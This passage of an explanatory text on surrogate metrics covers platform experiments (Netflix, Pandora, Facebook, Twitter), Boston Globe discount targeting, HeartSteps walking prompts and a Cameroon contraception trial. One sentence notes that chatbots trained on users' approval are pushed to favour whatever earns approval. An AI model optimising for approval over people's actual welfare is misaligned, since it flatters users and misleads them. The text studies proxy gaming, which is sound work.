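Real measures overlap, and ordinary regression can give near-duplicates erratic weights, such as a large positive coefficient on one and a large negative coefficient on the other. *Ridge regression* discourages this by minimising the sum of squared prediction errors plus a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared coefficients.

In the simple model, the penalty acts like extra noise and the attenuation factor becomes kσ_M²/(kσ_M² + σ_E² + λ). With four measures and λ = 4, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Ridge regression therefore increases the bias, and is worthwhile only if it reduces random error by more. With a single hidden state, the λ that minimises the total error is

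λ* = σ_η²(kσ_M² + σ_E²) / (nβ²σ_M²) − σ_E²,

or zero if this is negative. Here n is the number of people in the older records and σ_η² is the variance of the other influences on Y. With 36 measures, 1,000 people and both β and σ_η² equal to 1, the formula gives 0.04 − 4, so the best penalty is zero. The case for a penalty is stronger when records are few.

Lal and colleagues also simulated messier data, with 5,000 people, five hidden states, 30 measures and correlated noise. They compared ridge regression with two other methods that restrain the coefficients: lasso, which drops weak measures, and partial least squares, which merges measures into a few combinations. They tested the common shortcut of keeping only the ten measures with the largest coefficients as well.

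Ridge regression and partial least squares came closest to the true effect, with lasso just behind. The shortcut did worst, and its errors grew with the number of measures, because more measures meant more chance correlations with the outcome. All the methods did poorly when the number of hidden states grew and each had only six measures. The shortcut discards two-thirds of the measures, so its poor performance is better evidence for keeping them than for penalising their coefficients.

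The paper then returns to GAIN, the Californian welfare experiment, to predict the effect on employment in the ninth year. Ridge estimates came closer to the true effect with 32 earlier quarters of data than with 16, and adding earnings and welfare receipt brought them closer still. Ordinary regression did not improve with the extra measures. These results are encouraging, but even 16 quarters is four years, and payroll records are harder to inflate than clicks.

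### A change that moves every measure

Suppose the platform starts to favour clickbait, posts whose headlines promise more than they deliver. This raises clicks, visits and time spent directly, whatever it does to satisfaction. If each measure rises by an extra δ, then in the experiment

P_j = M + δW + E_j.

The older records predate the change, so the regression coefficients stay the same. But the change now moves each measure by τ + δ instead of τ, and the estimate becomes

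β(τ + δ) · kσ_M² / (kσ_M² + σ_E²).

As k grows, this approaches β(τ + δ), while the true effect is still βτ. The table compares a real improvement with clickbait that lowers satisfaction, using the same variances as before and β = 1.

| Number of measures | Estimate for a real improvement (τ = 1, δ = 0) | Estimate for clickbait (τ = −1, δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
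| Unlimited | 1 | 1 |
| **True effect** | **1** | **−1** |

The estimates are identical because both changes raise every measure by 1. For the real improvement, going from one measure to 36 cuts the error from 0.8 to 0.1. For clickbait, it increases the error from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging reduces random noise because the noise differs from one measure to the next, but it doesn't reduce δ, which is the same in all of them. A larger experiment would not help either.

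More measures do help if the change distorts only a few of them. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) gives the example of a treatment that affects authoritarian attitudes but also makes people more likely to agree with any survey statement. This second effect distorts only agree/disagree questions, and in the paper's simulations, adding valid measures reduces the bias. In the platform model, if clickbait shifts m of the k measures by δ each, the average shift is δm/k. With δ = 2 and one distorted measure out of 36, that is about 0.06.

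A distortion that affects only some measures is easier to notice, because those measures rise sharply while the others don't. Comparing measures may not help a platform much, since clicks, visits and time spent mostly come from the same sessions.

### What long experiments have found

Sigerson and colleagues held a one-day workshop for 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that early and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Microsoft researchers, for example, found no test in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

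Netflix has published one of the largest checks of whether short-term data can predict longer-term results. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared conclusions from 14 and 63 days of data in 200 tests of recommendation algorithms, covering 1,098 variants. They used each member's daily activity in the first 14 days to predict her average activity over all 63. The conclusions (significantly better, significantly worse or neither) agreed about 95% of the time. If Netflix had launched every change that looked significantly better after 14 days, 79% of its launches would also have been significantly better at 63 days, and none would have been significantly worse. It would have missed 35% of the changes that were significantly better at 63 days.

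Much of the 95% agreement comes from variants with no significant effect. About 79% of variants had no significant effect at 63 days, so a rule that always answered "no effect" would have been right that often. The 95% figure also looks slightly too high. The paper reports that 86.5% of variants had no significant effect according to the index, and the 7.5-point gap between the two shares limits agreement to 92.5%. The first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average, and two months is not very long.

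Two-week tests may still be worthwhile even though they miss a third of the improvements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more of them to make up for the missed improvements, while the shorter length could allow up to four times as many tests. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

The known exceptions tend to involve changes in the quality of what people see, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the examples below, and the one about notifications comes from Sigerson and colleagues.

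| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group | Activity up after one month (about 0.4% more posts seen) | Activity down after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

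At Facebook, the terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages full of advertising. This fits the model with a shared shift, in which clickbait immediately raises activity but lowers satisfaction, which eventually drives people away. Cunningham and colleagues do not give the size of the two-year decline, so it is unclear how much harm the mistake would have done.

An early result can have the right sign and still be far too small. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, varied the number of advertisements on Pandora, an internet radio service, for 21 months from June 2014. The experiment covered almost 35 million listeners. Nine groups had different combinations of three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of one, 1.5 or two advertisements per break, while a larger control group kept Pandora's usual schedule. Pandora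 could not always fill the slots, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour.

By the final month, each extra advertisement per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%. Only 18% of the loss came from shorter listening on the days people used Pandora. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all. At first, a 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%, but this rose to 0.07% and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A company that relied on a one-month test would have counted only about a third of the lost listening when weighing it against advertising revenue.

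More advertising also led more people to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription. Anyone who used subscriptions to measure satisfaction would have concluded that listeners liked the extra ads. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. The gain in subscriptions is therefore visible long before the full loss of listeners.

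### Choosing changes by their scores

Reversals could become more common if platforms optimised harder for early measures. Suppose a platform has 100 possible changes. Ninety-seven raise satisfaction and every early measure by less than 1. The other three are clickbait, which raises every early measure by 1 and lowers satisfaction by 1. The early measures move in the same direction as satisfaction for 97 of the changes, but a platform that launches the highest-scoring changes first will start with the clickbait.

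One workshop participant described how a team could make its own proxy metric unreliable. If past tests show that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60, the team might send everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications would raise activity on day seven, but that activity would no longer be a useful predictor of activity after 60 days.

The existing evidence is not enough to determine how serious the problem is. Platforms usually stop tests early when effects are very large, so few long experiments involve drastic changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

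Netflix has tried judging a measure by the decisions it would lead to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to estimate the total long-run gain from different launch rules. A new combination of early measures did better than the old one, and Netflix adopted it. This method is more informative than a correlation, but the 123 tests were run before teams were trying to raise the new combined score.

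Past experiments can also make an early measure look like a better predictor of long-run effects than it is. If one group happens to contain more heavy users, its early and late activity will both be higher, regardless of the change being tested. Early and late "effects" appear strongly related even when researchers reshuffle users into fake groups with no difference in treatment. One solution is to split each experiment's users in half at random and estimate the early effects from one half and the long-run effects from the other, so that the chance differences in the two estimates are independent.

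### Staying on a platform and benefiting from it

These experiments use long-run activity as the outcome, which platforms can measure if they wait. But activity is not the same as users' welfare, since someone may open an app every day for years and wish she didn't.

Experiments have revealed little about wellbeing itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change intended to promote "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in wellbeing between users who had the change and users who had gone without it for six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not measurably change.

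Effects this small are hard to detect. A simple test needs about 6,300 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Such experiments also miss how ranking changes what publishers and other users post, because those changes affect both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform could harm its users even if its only goal were to make them happy. They assume each person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and measure welfare by the reflective side's judgement.

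In their model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Until she has had enough, each item is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would have been worth 1 to her elsewhere. With probability p, an item hooks her impulsive side, and she goes on to the next one whether she wants to or not.

On average, she looks at 1/(1 − q) items before she has had enough. She then stays for another p/(1 − p) items, which cost her time and give her nothing. The averages are therefore

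session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

She knows all this in advance and does not visit if her expected welfare is negative. The table shows four kinds of content, each with v = 2.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
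| Much harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these produce sessions of ten items, but one gives the user a welfare of 10 and the other a welfare of zero. A platform that sees only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making its content harder to stop, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, beyond which the user stops visiting. When p is the only thing the platform can change, the content that maximises engagement always leaves her with zero welfare.

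Compulsive content may also be more enjoyable. If v = 2 + p, making the content harder to stop consuming first raises welfare from 5 to about 6.5, as the average session grows from 5 items to 6.2. Beyond that point, over-optimisation reduces welfare, which reaches zero when sessions average 14.5 items. Session length rises smoothly even as welfare peaks and begins to fall.

In this model, long-run retention is a better guide to user welfare than session length, because people stop visiting when they expect it to make them worse off. But retention only shows that welfare is not negative, since a user with a welfare of 0.1 returns just as one with a welfare of 10 does. The model also assumes that people correctly foresee how long they will stay, and it does not include addiction, in which past use changes what people later want. In reality, some people may keep returning to a service that makes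 them worse off.

### Estimating what users value

A platform might instead try to estimate value from several kinds of behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for tweets that Twitter recommended through notifications, using three days of data on millions of users. They assumed that a user either values a notification or does not. They also needed an *anchor*, a behaviour whose relation to value is assumed from the start. They chose pressing the "See less often" button, assuming that users never press it for notifications they value.

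A simplified example shows how an anchor works. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 1% of the total. They press it only on notifications they do not value, so they press it on 2% of that half. If users press the button on only 0.2% of the notifications they retweet, then a tenth of the retweeted notifications (0.2 ÷ 2) had no value to them, and a retweet implies a 90% chance that the user valued the notification.

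This reasoning fails when the behaviour itself makes people more likely to press the button. Users often open a tweet before deciding they dislike it. If users press the button on 3% of opened notifications, the same calculation gives an impossible 150% chance that an opened notification had no value. The simplest version of the Twitter model produced similarly impossible results for almost every behaviour. Milli and colleagues fixed this by letting the chance of pressing the button depend on both the notification's value and whether the user had clicked on or opened it.

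| Behaviour | Chance of value without this link | Chance of value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

The right-hand column looks sensible, with a reply counting for more than a click. But one change in the assumptions turned a click from evidence against value into evidence for it. The exact percentages also depend on the assumptions that users valued half of all notifications and none of those Twitter had sent at random. The researchers checked whether the results looked plausible but did not compare them with users' own answers about what they valued.

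An anchor such as the "See less often" button could help with clickbait, because disappointed users may press it even while clicks and visits rise. This works only if users can easily find the button and do use it. If a platform rewarded its teams for reducing presses, they would have a reason to hide the button.

### Asking Twitter users

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

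Overall, readers rated the tweets from the engagement-based ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and made readers feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so for political tweets, the ranking that increased time spent was not the one readers said they preferred.

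The researchers then picked the ten tweets each person had said she most wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents remained about as common. What people say they want is only a proxy for their welfare, and following it could leave them with a narrower view of politics.

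The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The re-ranking also used only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find respectful posts from the other political side that people would like to read.

### The case for engagement

Engagement contains information about what people want. In 2020, when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users with such feeds were also less likely to keep coming back, even after months or years. A feed that loses users for years is probably failing to show them things they value, even if people regretted some of the time they spent on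 the ranked feeds.

The chronological feeds also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds used quality terms as well as predicted engagement, so the difference cannot be attributed to predicted engagement alone.

Alternatives to engagement have their own weaknesses. Surveys reach only a small fraction of users, and the answers depend heavily on wording. On one platform, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was only about 0.2. Few people use the available controls, and their choices partly reflect the default. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let people hide the like counts on their posts, only 0.72% did so, but 35% left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default.

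Engagement seems to measure user satisfaction least reliably for the most popular posts, which a platform that ranks by engagement promotes most heavily. In 2018 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis found that users called the posts with the greatest reach "bad for the world" more often than average.

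The best approach is probably to keep engagement as a metric and add others that clickbait does not also improve. Facebook tried this by using people's dismissals of posts to predict what they would dislike. Users' ratings of whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. In a separate 15-day test, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

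A platform that ranks posts by predicted survey answers has a reason to favour whatever gets good answers, a problem that also affects chatbots trained on users' approval. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least a few long experiments to check early measures, even when most decisions have to be quick. If the platform also used those experiments to ask users questions that the ranking does not use, it could learn whether the changes that kept people coming back had benefited them.

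## Newspaper discounts and walking prompts assigned by surrogate rewards

A platform launching a change for all its users needs to know whether the change helps on average. A treatment rule gives different people different actions, so its surrogate must lead to the right choice for each kind of person. The surrogate doesn't have to get the average effect right to do this, and one that gets the average exactly right can still lead to the wrong choice for everyone.

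### The right average and the wrong rule

Suppose half of a newspaper's subscribers are thinking of cancelling and the other half are settled. The newspaper can offer a discount. Two surrogate indices, built from different early data, estimate the discount's effect on Y, the newspaper's revenue over three years.

| | Effect on wavering subscribers | Effect on settled subscribers | Average effect | Who gets the discount | True gain per subscriber |
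|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +$60 | −$20 | +$20 | Wavering | $30 |
| Index A | +$20 | −$40 | −$10 | Wavering | $30 |
| Index B | −$10 | +$50 | +$20 | Settled | −$10 |

Index A leads to the best possible rule, even though it is $30 too low on average and makes the discount appear to lose money. Index B has the correct average but leads to the worst possible rule, with a regret of $40 per subscriber.

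Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, state the requirement formally. Let τ_Y(x) be the action's average effect on welfare among people with characteristics x, after subtracting any cost, and let τ_S(x) be its effect on the surrogate. The best rule, h_Y, treats people for whom τ_Y(x) is positive, and the surrogate's rule, h_S, treats those for whom τ_S(x) is positive. They prove that the second rule does as well as the first if and only if it never treats people whom the action harms and never passes over people whom it would help. Otherwise the regret is

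E[ τ_Y(X) · (h_Y(X) − h_S(X)) ],

so each wrong choice counts in proportion to what is at stake. For index B, this gives ½ · 60 + ½ · 20 = 40.

The surrogate paradox from the heart trials can also make a treatment rule harmful. Xu and colleagues construct a case in which the correlation between S and Y can be arbitrarily close to 1, but the treatment raises the surrogate and lowers welfare for everybody, so a rule based on the surrogate harms everyone by treating them.

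When places are limited, as they were in the hospital programme, a surrogate with the right sign for every group can still fail, because it also has to rank people correctly. Suppose treatment raises welfare by 3 in one half of the population and by 1 in the other, while the surrogate shows gains of 3 and 5. If only half the population can be treated, the best rule gains 1.5 per person, drawing lots gains 1, and the surrogate's rule gains 0.5.

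To estimate these quantities, researchers need a study that recorded both the action and welfare. The surrogate can come from a second study of similar people.

### Discounts at the Boston Globe

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) builds a rule of this kind to help the *Boston Globe* keep its digital subscribers. Here Y is the newspaper's revenue over three years, not its readers' utility. Most subscribers would stay without a discount, so giving them one only loses revenue.

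The first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers. The *Globe* cut the price for 806 of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks, which cost it $15.52 for each person who would have stayed anyway. Subscribers with a higher predicted risk of cancelling had a higher chance of getting the discount, up to 50%. The researchers gave everyone some chance because they otherwise could not have estimated how the discount affects people with a low predicted risk.

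The surrogates were the revenue from each subscriber over the next six months and the number of articles she read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. Yang and colleagues used records from 2015 to 2018 to combine these into a surrogate index, which was the predicted revenue from each subscriber over three years. Six months is long enough to include subscribers' reactions when the discount ends.

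They then had to work out who should get a discount. For each subscriber, they calculated a score for each option w (discount or no discount):

score(w) = m(X, w) + 1[W = w] · (Ŷ − m(X, w)) / P(W = w | X).

Here m(X, w) is a forecast of her predicted revenue under option w, made from her characteristics alone. Ŷ is her surrogate index, which also uses her behavior during the six months. The term 1[W = w] is 1 for the option she received and 0 for the other.

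Suppose the forecasts for one subscriber are $810 with the discount and $800 without it. She had a 10% chance of the discount and received it, and her index was $812. Her score with the discount is 810 + (812 − 810)/0.1 = $830 and her score without it is $800, a difference of $30 in favour of the discount. Dividing by 0.1 gives her forecast error more weight, to represent similar people who did not get the discount. Because the researchers set the probabilities, errors in the forecasts do not bias the average score. A classification algorithm then looked for characteristics associated with positive differences.

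The resulting rule would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. It favours newer subscribers, those who read a moderate number of sports articles, and those with the highest risk of cancelling. But it also favours some subscribers with a very low risk, whom the usual practice of targeting likely cancellers would miss. A subscriber's risk of cancelling doesn't show how much a discount would change that risk, just as the job training centres' placement rates don't show how much the training improved people's chances of finding work.

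In July 2019 the *Globe* used this rule in a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers. To keep some randomness, the researchers resampled the first experiment's data many times and learned a rule from each sample. If 70% of these rules selected a subscriber for treatment, she had a 70% chance of receiving it. The 5,688 people selected each received one of six offers at random: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card, or one of four discounts.

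The researchers then learned a new rule from the second experiment. Under this rule, about a quarter of subscribers would get nothing, about a quarter would get only the thank-you email, and nearly all the rest would get a discount to $5.99 for four or eight weeks. These were the smallest discounts on offer and reduced cancellations most.

| | Predicted gain per subscriber over three years (95% interval) | Predicted total |
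|---|---|---|
| Rule from first experiment | $40 ($10 to $75) | $1.7 million |
| Rule from second experiment | $30 ($12 to $50) | $2.8 million |

Both gains are relative to the existing policy of offering no discounts. The combined $4–5 million, which Yang and colleagues describe as the method's impact on revenue, is a projection of what the learned rules would have earned from these subscribers. It measures revenue with the same surrogate index that the rules were designed to maximise.

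### A check with little power

Once the researchers had 18 months of revenue from the first experiment, they could check part of this by learning one rule from that revenue and another from a six-month index predicting it. The index-based rule earned $8 less per subscriber than the other, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. A rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months was not detectably better than offering no discounts, so the index improved on using early revenue alone.

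Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had low power. Only 806 people had received the discount, and in Yang and colleagues' simulations, the chance of detecting its effect reached 80% only if the discount cut cancellations by more than 20%. A difference between two rules is even harder to detect because it depends only on the subscribers the rules treat differently. The interval includes a loss of $24 per subscriber, or about $1.1 million across the first experiment.

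The two rules agreed on 72% of subscribers, only slightly more than the roughly 67% expected by chance if each rule treated 21% of people, as the three-year rule did.

The case for the index is stronger in theory, because a rule based on it can still make the right choice when the index is somewhat wrong. Suppose the index is never off by more than $15 for any kind of subscriber. If it predicts that a discount will gain $40, the discount will make money. If it predicts a gain of $5, the discount could lose up to $10. The rule can therefore make mistakes only in close calls, where the predicted gain or loss is no more than $15. The *Globe* probably had many close calls, since a discount for someone who would have stayed anyway loses only about $15.

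A rule learned from actual long-run outcomes may also be a weak benchmark. *Doing More with Less* shows that such rules can fail when the outcome is the sum of many repeated purchases, because unexplained differences between customers accumulate over time. It therefore recommends a surrogate index built from short-term outcomes. This noise matters even more when an algorithm has to learn from one person's data.

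### A less noisy reward for HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to be active by suggesting walks. Its designers use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which Y is the user's commitment to being active, which the app can measure directly only through a survey. The app also records the user's steps in the half hour after a prompt (S) and her engagement with the app (G).

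The algorithm could use Y itself as the reward, or it could use the value of Y predicted from S and G. The prediction is less noisy because of the law of total variance, which *Continuous Attribution of Episodical Outcomes for More Efficient and Targeted Online Measurement* (2022) uses in the same way for online products:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(Y | S)].

The left side is the variance of the raw outcome and the first term on the right is the variance of the prediction. The last term cannot be negative, so the prediction never varies more than the outcome.

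In HeartSteps the difference is enormous. From the pooled data of earlier users, Gao and colleagues estimated

predicted Y = −0.005 + 0.029·S + 0.012·G + 0.861·(yesterday's Y).

With engagement and yesterday's commitment held fixed, unpredictable variation in steps has a variance of about 0.97, so it adds 0.029² × 0.97 = 0.0008 to the variance of the prediction. Influences on commitment that the equation omits have a variance of 0.24. The raw outcome is therefore nearly 300 times as variable as the predicted one, and detecting a small effect from it might take several years of prompts for a single user.

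As with the surrogate index, the saving is real only if prompts affect commitment through steps and engagement alone. The coefficients also have to be roughly right, because a prompt can raise steps and lower engagement, and the two coefficients then determine whether it is worth sending. If steps were the only surrogate, an error in the size of their coefficient would rescale every estimated effect and leave the app's choices unchanged.

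Surrogates can also help the app judge the user's current state. In a simulation based on HeartSteps, *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) found that an algorithm earned more reward when it accounted for how the user had responded to earlier prompts that day.

### Prompts that help today and cost engagement later

Suppose a prompt makes a fully engaged user walk ten extra minutes, and its effect is proportional to her engagement. A prompt at 80% engagement then adds eight minutes, and one at 60% adds six. Each prompt lowers her engagement by 20 percentage points, and each day without one restores 20 points.

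If the app prompts her every day, she walks 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 extra minutes in the first five days and none in the next five, because by then she ignores the prompts. If it prompts her every other day, she is fully engaged each time, so the five prompts add 10 minutes each, or 50 in total. An app whose reward counted only the same day's walking would choose daily prompts, because each of the first five adds some walking that day.

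One solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each prompt. With a penalty of nine minutes, a prompt is worth sending at full engagement (10 − 9 = 1) but not at 80% (8 − 9 = −1), so the app prompts every other day. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) takes this approach for an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Its reward deliberately differs from the true target, brushing time, in order to increase it. The penalty is difficult to choose. In the walking example, five minutes would be too low and 11 would stop the prompts altogether.

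Gao and colleagues instead have the algorithm plan ahead, giving each day's commitment 90% of the weight of the day before. Surveys annoy people too, so each day the app decides whether to ask about the user's commitment before deciding whether to send a prompt. Asking helps the app choose that day's prompt and improves its model of the user, but may lower her engagement later. On days without a survey, the app estimates her commitment from her steps and how often she is active without a prompt.

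All the results for this design come from simulation. Gao and colleagues modelled 42 users on data from HeartSteps participants, but they had no data on how much surveys harm engagement, so they set that by hand. They compared selective surveys with daily surveys and no surveys, under nine combinations of this harm and how much the benefit of a prompt depends on commitment.

Daily surveys did best in the three combinations where surveys did no harm. Where surveys did some harm, sending none did best in four combinations and selective surveys did best in two. In the two that favored selective surveys, the researchers had made the benefit of prompts depend on commitment more strongly than it did in the HeartSteps data. The simulations therefore give little reason to expect selective surveys to increase activity among users like those in HeartSteps. They do suggest that the app can learn nearly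 as much about how commitment changes from a few surveys as from daily ones.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor algorithm for a nine-month trial with heart patients, about 75 of whom will receive prompts it chooses. The algorithm can send a prompt twice a day from Monday to Saturday, but the outcome, how much patients enjoy being active, is measured weekly at best, so at least twelve decisions share each measurement. If prompts make the app seem less useful, the harm to enjoyment takes another week to appear.

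In simulations built from the data of 28 earlier participants, only one of five learning methods did better than sending prompts at random half the time. That method used steps and other early signs to divide each week's result among the 12 decisions. Its advantage was small when prompts were about as effective as in the earlier data, and became clear only when the researchers made the simulated prompts more effective.

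### Rules that produce their own data

An adaptive rule determines which data it collects next. Suppose a walking app has two messages. The friendly one adds 200 steps and raises commitment by 0.2 standard deviations, while the nagging one adds 300 steps and lowers commitment by 0.1 standard deviations. An app rewarded for steps will soon send most of its 1,000 users the nagging message. Each week's data will then correctly show that nagging produces more steps, but step counts can't show the fall in commitment, however many the app collects.

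The rule also breaks comparability between the new data and the old data on which its reward is based. People who walked a lot in the old data may have wanted to, whereas people in the new data walk because the app keeps prompting them. The same number of steps therefore reflects less commitment in the new data.

The app can discover the mistake only by measuring commitment while some people still receive the friendly message. The table shows how long it would need to survey 50 different users a week, chosen at random, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.3 between the messages.

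| Share of users who get the friendly message | Surveyed users who got it, per week | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 7 |
| 10% | 5 | 19 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 176 |

The more completely the app adopts the wrong message, the longer it takes to discover the mistake. Choosing whom to survey shortens that time considerably. With a 10% share, surveying 25 people from each group would bring it back to seven weeks.

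### Randomisation, holdouts and refitting

The simplest safeguard is to keep every option in use. The heart patients' app will keep the chance of sending a prompt between 10% and 90%. When the rule is right, this means the designer knowingly gives some people the worse option. If nagging were better by 0.3, a 10% floor would leave 100 of the 1,000 users worse off by that amount. The loss seems small for the heart patients, since most of the learning methods did no better than chance in simulation.

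The *Globe*'s method has no such floor. If every resampled rule assigns a subscriber the same option, she has no chance of receiving the alternative, and Yang and colleagues suggest adding limits in such cases. The randomisation also reflects only uncertainty about the effect on predicted revenue. If the index were badly wrong but the data were plentiful, the resampled rules would all assign the same wrong option.

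To test the surrogate as well, a designer can keep a *holdout*, a random group that the rule is not applied to, and measure Y for everyone after a year or two. Sigerson and colleagues report that holdouts take considerable engineering work and deny some users a better service, so platforms usually reserve them for their most important changes. Holdouts are also harder to interpret when the rule is adaptive, because it keeps changing during the test. The rule changes if it learns from the holdout's data, but if the designer keeps that data separate, the resulting rule may differ from the one the company eventually launches.

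Surrogacy is also harder to achieve when the rule is permanent. The *Globe*'s first discount ended after eight weeks, so six months of records could plausibly capture its effects. If an app keeps sending prompts after it measures the surrogates, the later prompts also affect its users, so surrogacy fails even if the surrogates captured everything the earlier prompts did.

The last remedy is to refit the rule regularly. The heart patients' app will update its rule every Monday night, and the *Globe* relearned its rule after the second experiment. Only one discount was offered in both *Globe* experiments, and its effects differed somewhat, so Yang and colleagues discarded the older data. They attribute the difference to a change in how subscribers respond. Another possible explanation is that the discount was automatic in the first experiment, while subscribers in the second had to click a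 button within a day to claim it. Discarding old data protects against changes in response but makes the new estimates less precise.

Refitting the rule on newer six-month data does not correct the surrogate index. If the *Globe*'s index overvalues readers of sports articles, the refitted rule will overvalue them too. To correct the index, the newspaper has to add data on subscribers whose long-run revenue it has since observed, and three-year revenue from the first experiment was not available until August 2021.

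## Contraceptive counselling in Cameroon: welfare as what people would choose

The *Boston Globe* can correct its index once it has three years of revenue data. A family planning clinic can count its clients' pregnancies after a year, but the count doesn't show how much better or worse off the women are. A trial at a women's hospital in Yaoundé, Cameroon, assigned prices and advice to reduce predicted pregnancies. Kasy, commenting on the trial, suggested judging such policies by what the women themselves would choose.

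### Prices, formats and a predicted pregnancy

The hospital offers two long-acting contraceptives, the implant and the copper intrauterine device (IUD), and two short-acting ones, the pill and an injection that women must repeat every three months. Athey, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, set out an experiment to increase the use of the long-acting methods. Nurses counselled clients with a tablet app, which randomly set the price of the long-acting methods at 4,000, 2,000 or 1,000 CFA francs (about $7.30, $3.60 and $1.80) or made them free.

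The app also assigned one of two counselling formats. In the standard format, the nurse briefly describes every method and the client decides which to discuss in detail. In the other format, the app ranks the methods by the client's plans, medical history and feelings about side effects, and the nurse suggests starting with the top one. Four prices and two formats make eight treatments. For women who arrived set on a particular method, the app randomised only the price.

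The algorithm's task was to minimise the average of

α · F + 0.000013 · C.

F is the predicted chance of an unwanted pregnancy within a year. It depends only on the method the woman leaves with: 0.05% for the implant, 0.8% for the IUD, 6% for the pill, 9% for the injection and 25% for none of these. (A later article by the team swaps the pill and injection figures.) C is the subsidy in francs. The weight α is 1 for adults and rises to 2 for 15-year-olds. For an adult, preventing one predicted pregnancy is therefore worth about 77,000 francs, or $140.

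Suppose 35% of adults would buy an implant at full price and the rest would leave with nothing. The average score is 0.163. If free implants raise take-up to 50%, the score improves to 0.151. If they raise it only to 40%, the score worsens to 0.171, because the hospital also pays for the 35% who would have bought one anyway.

After a pilot, the plan has three phases. In the learning phase, the algorithm looks for the best treatment in each of four groups, defined by age and whether the client has recently given birth. The researchers did not let prices depend on whether a client already had a method in mind, since women could misstate that to get a bigger discount. In the evaluation phase, 64% of clients get the treatment the algorithm selected, 16% get the standard format at full price, and 20% get a treatment at random. Interviewers then phone the women 2, 16 and 52 weeks after their visit.

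### Exploration sampling

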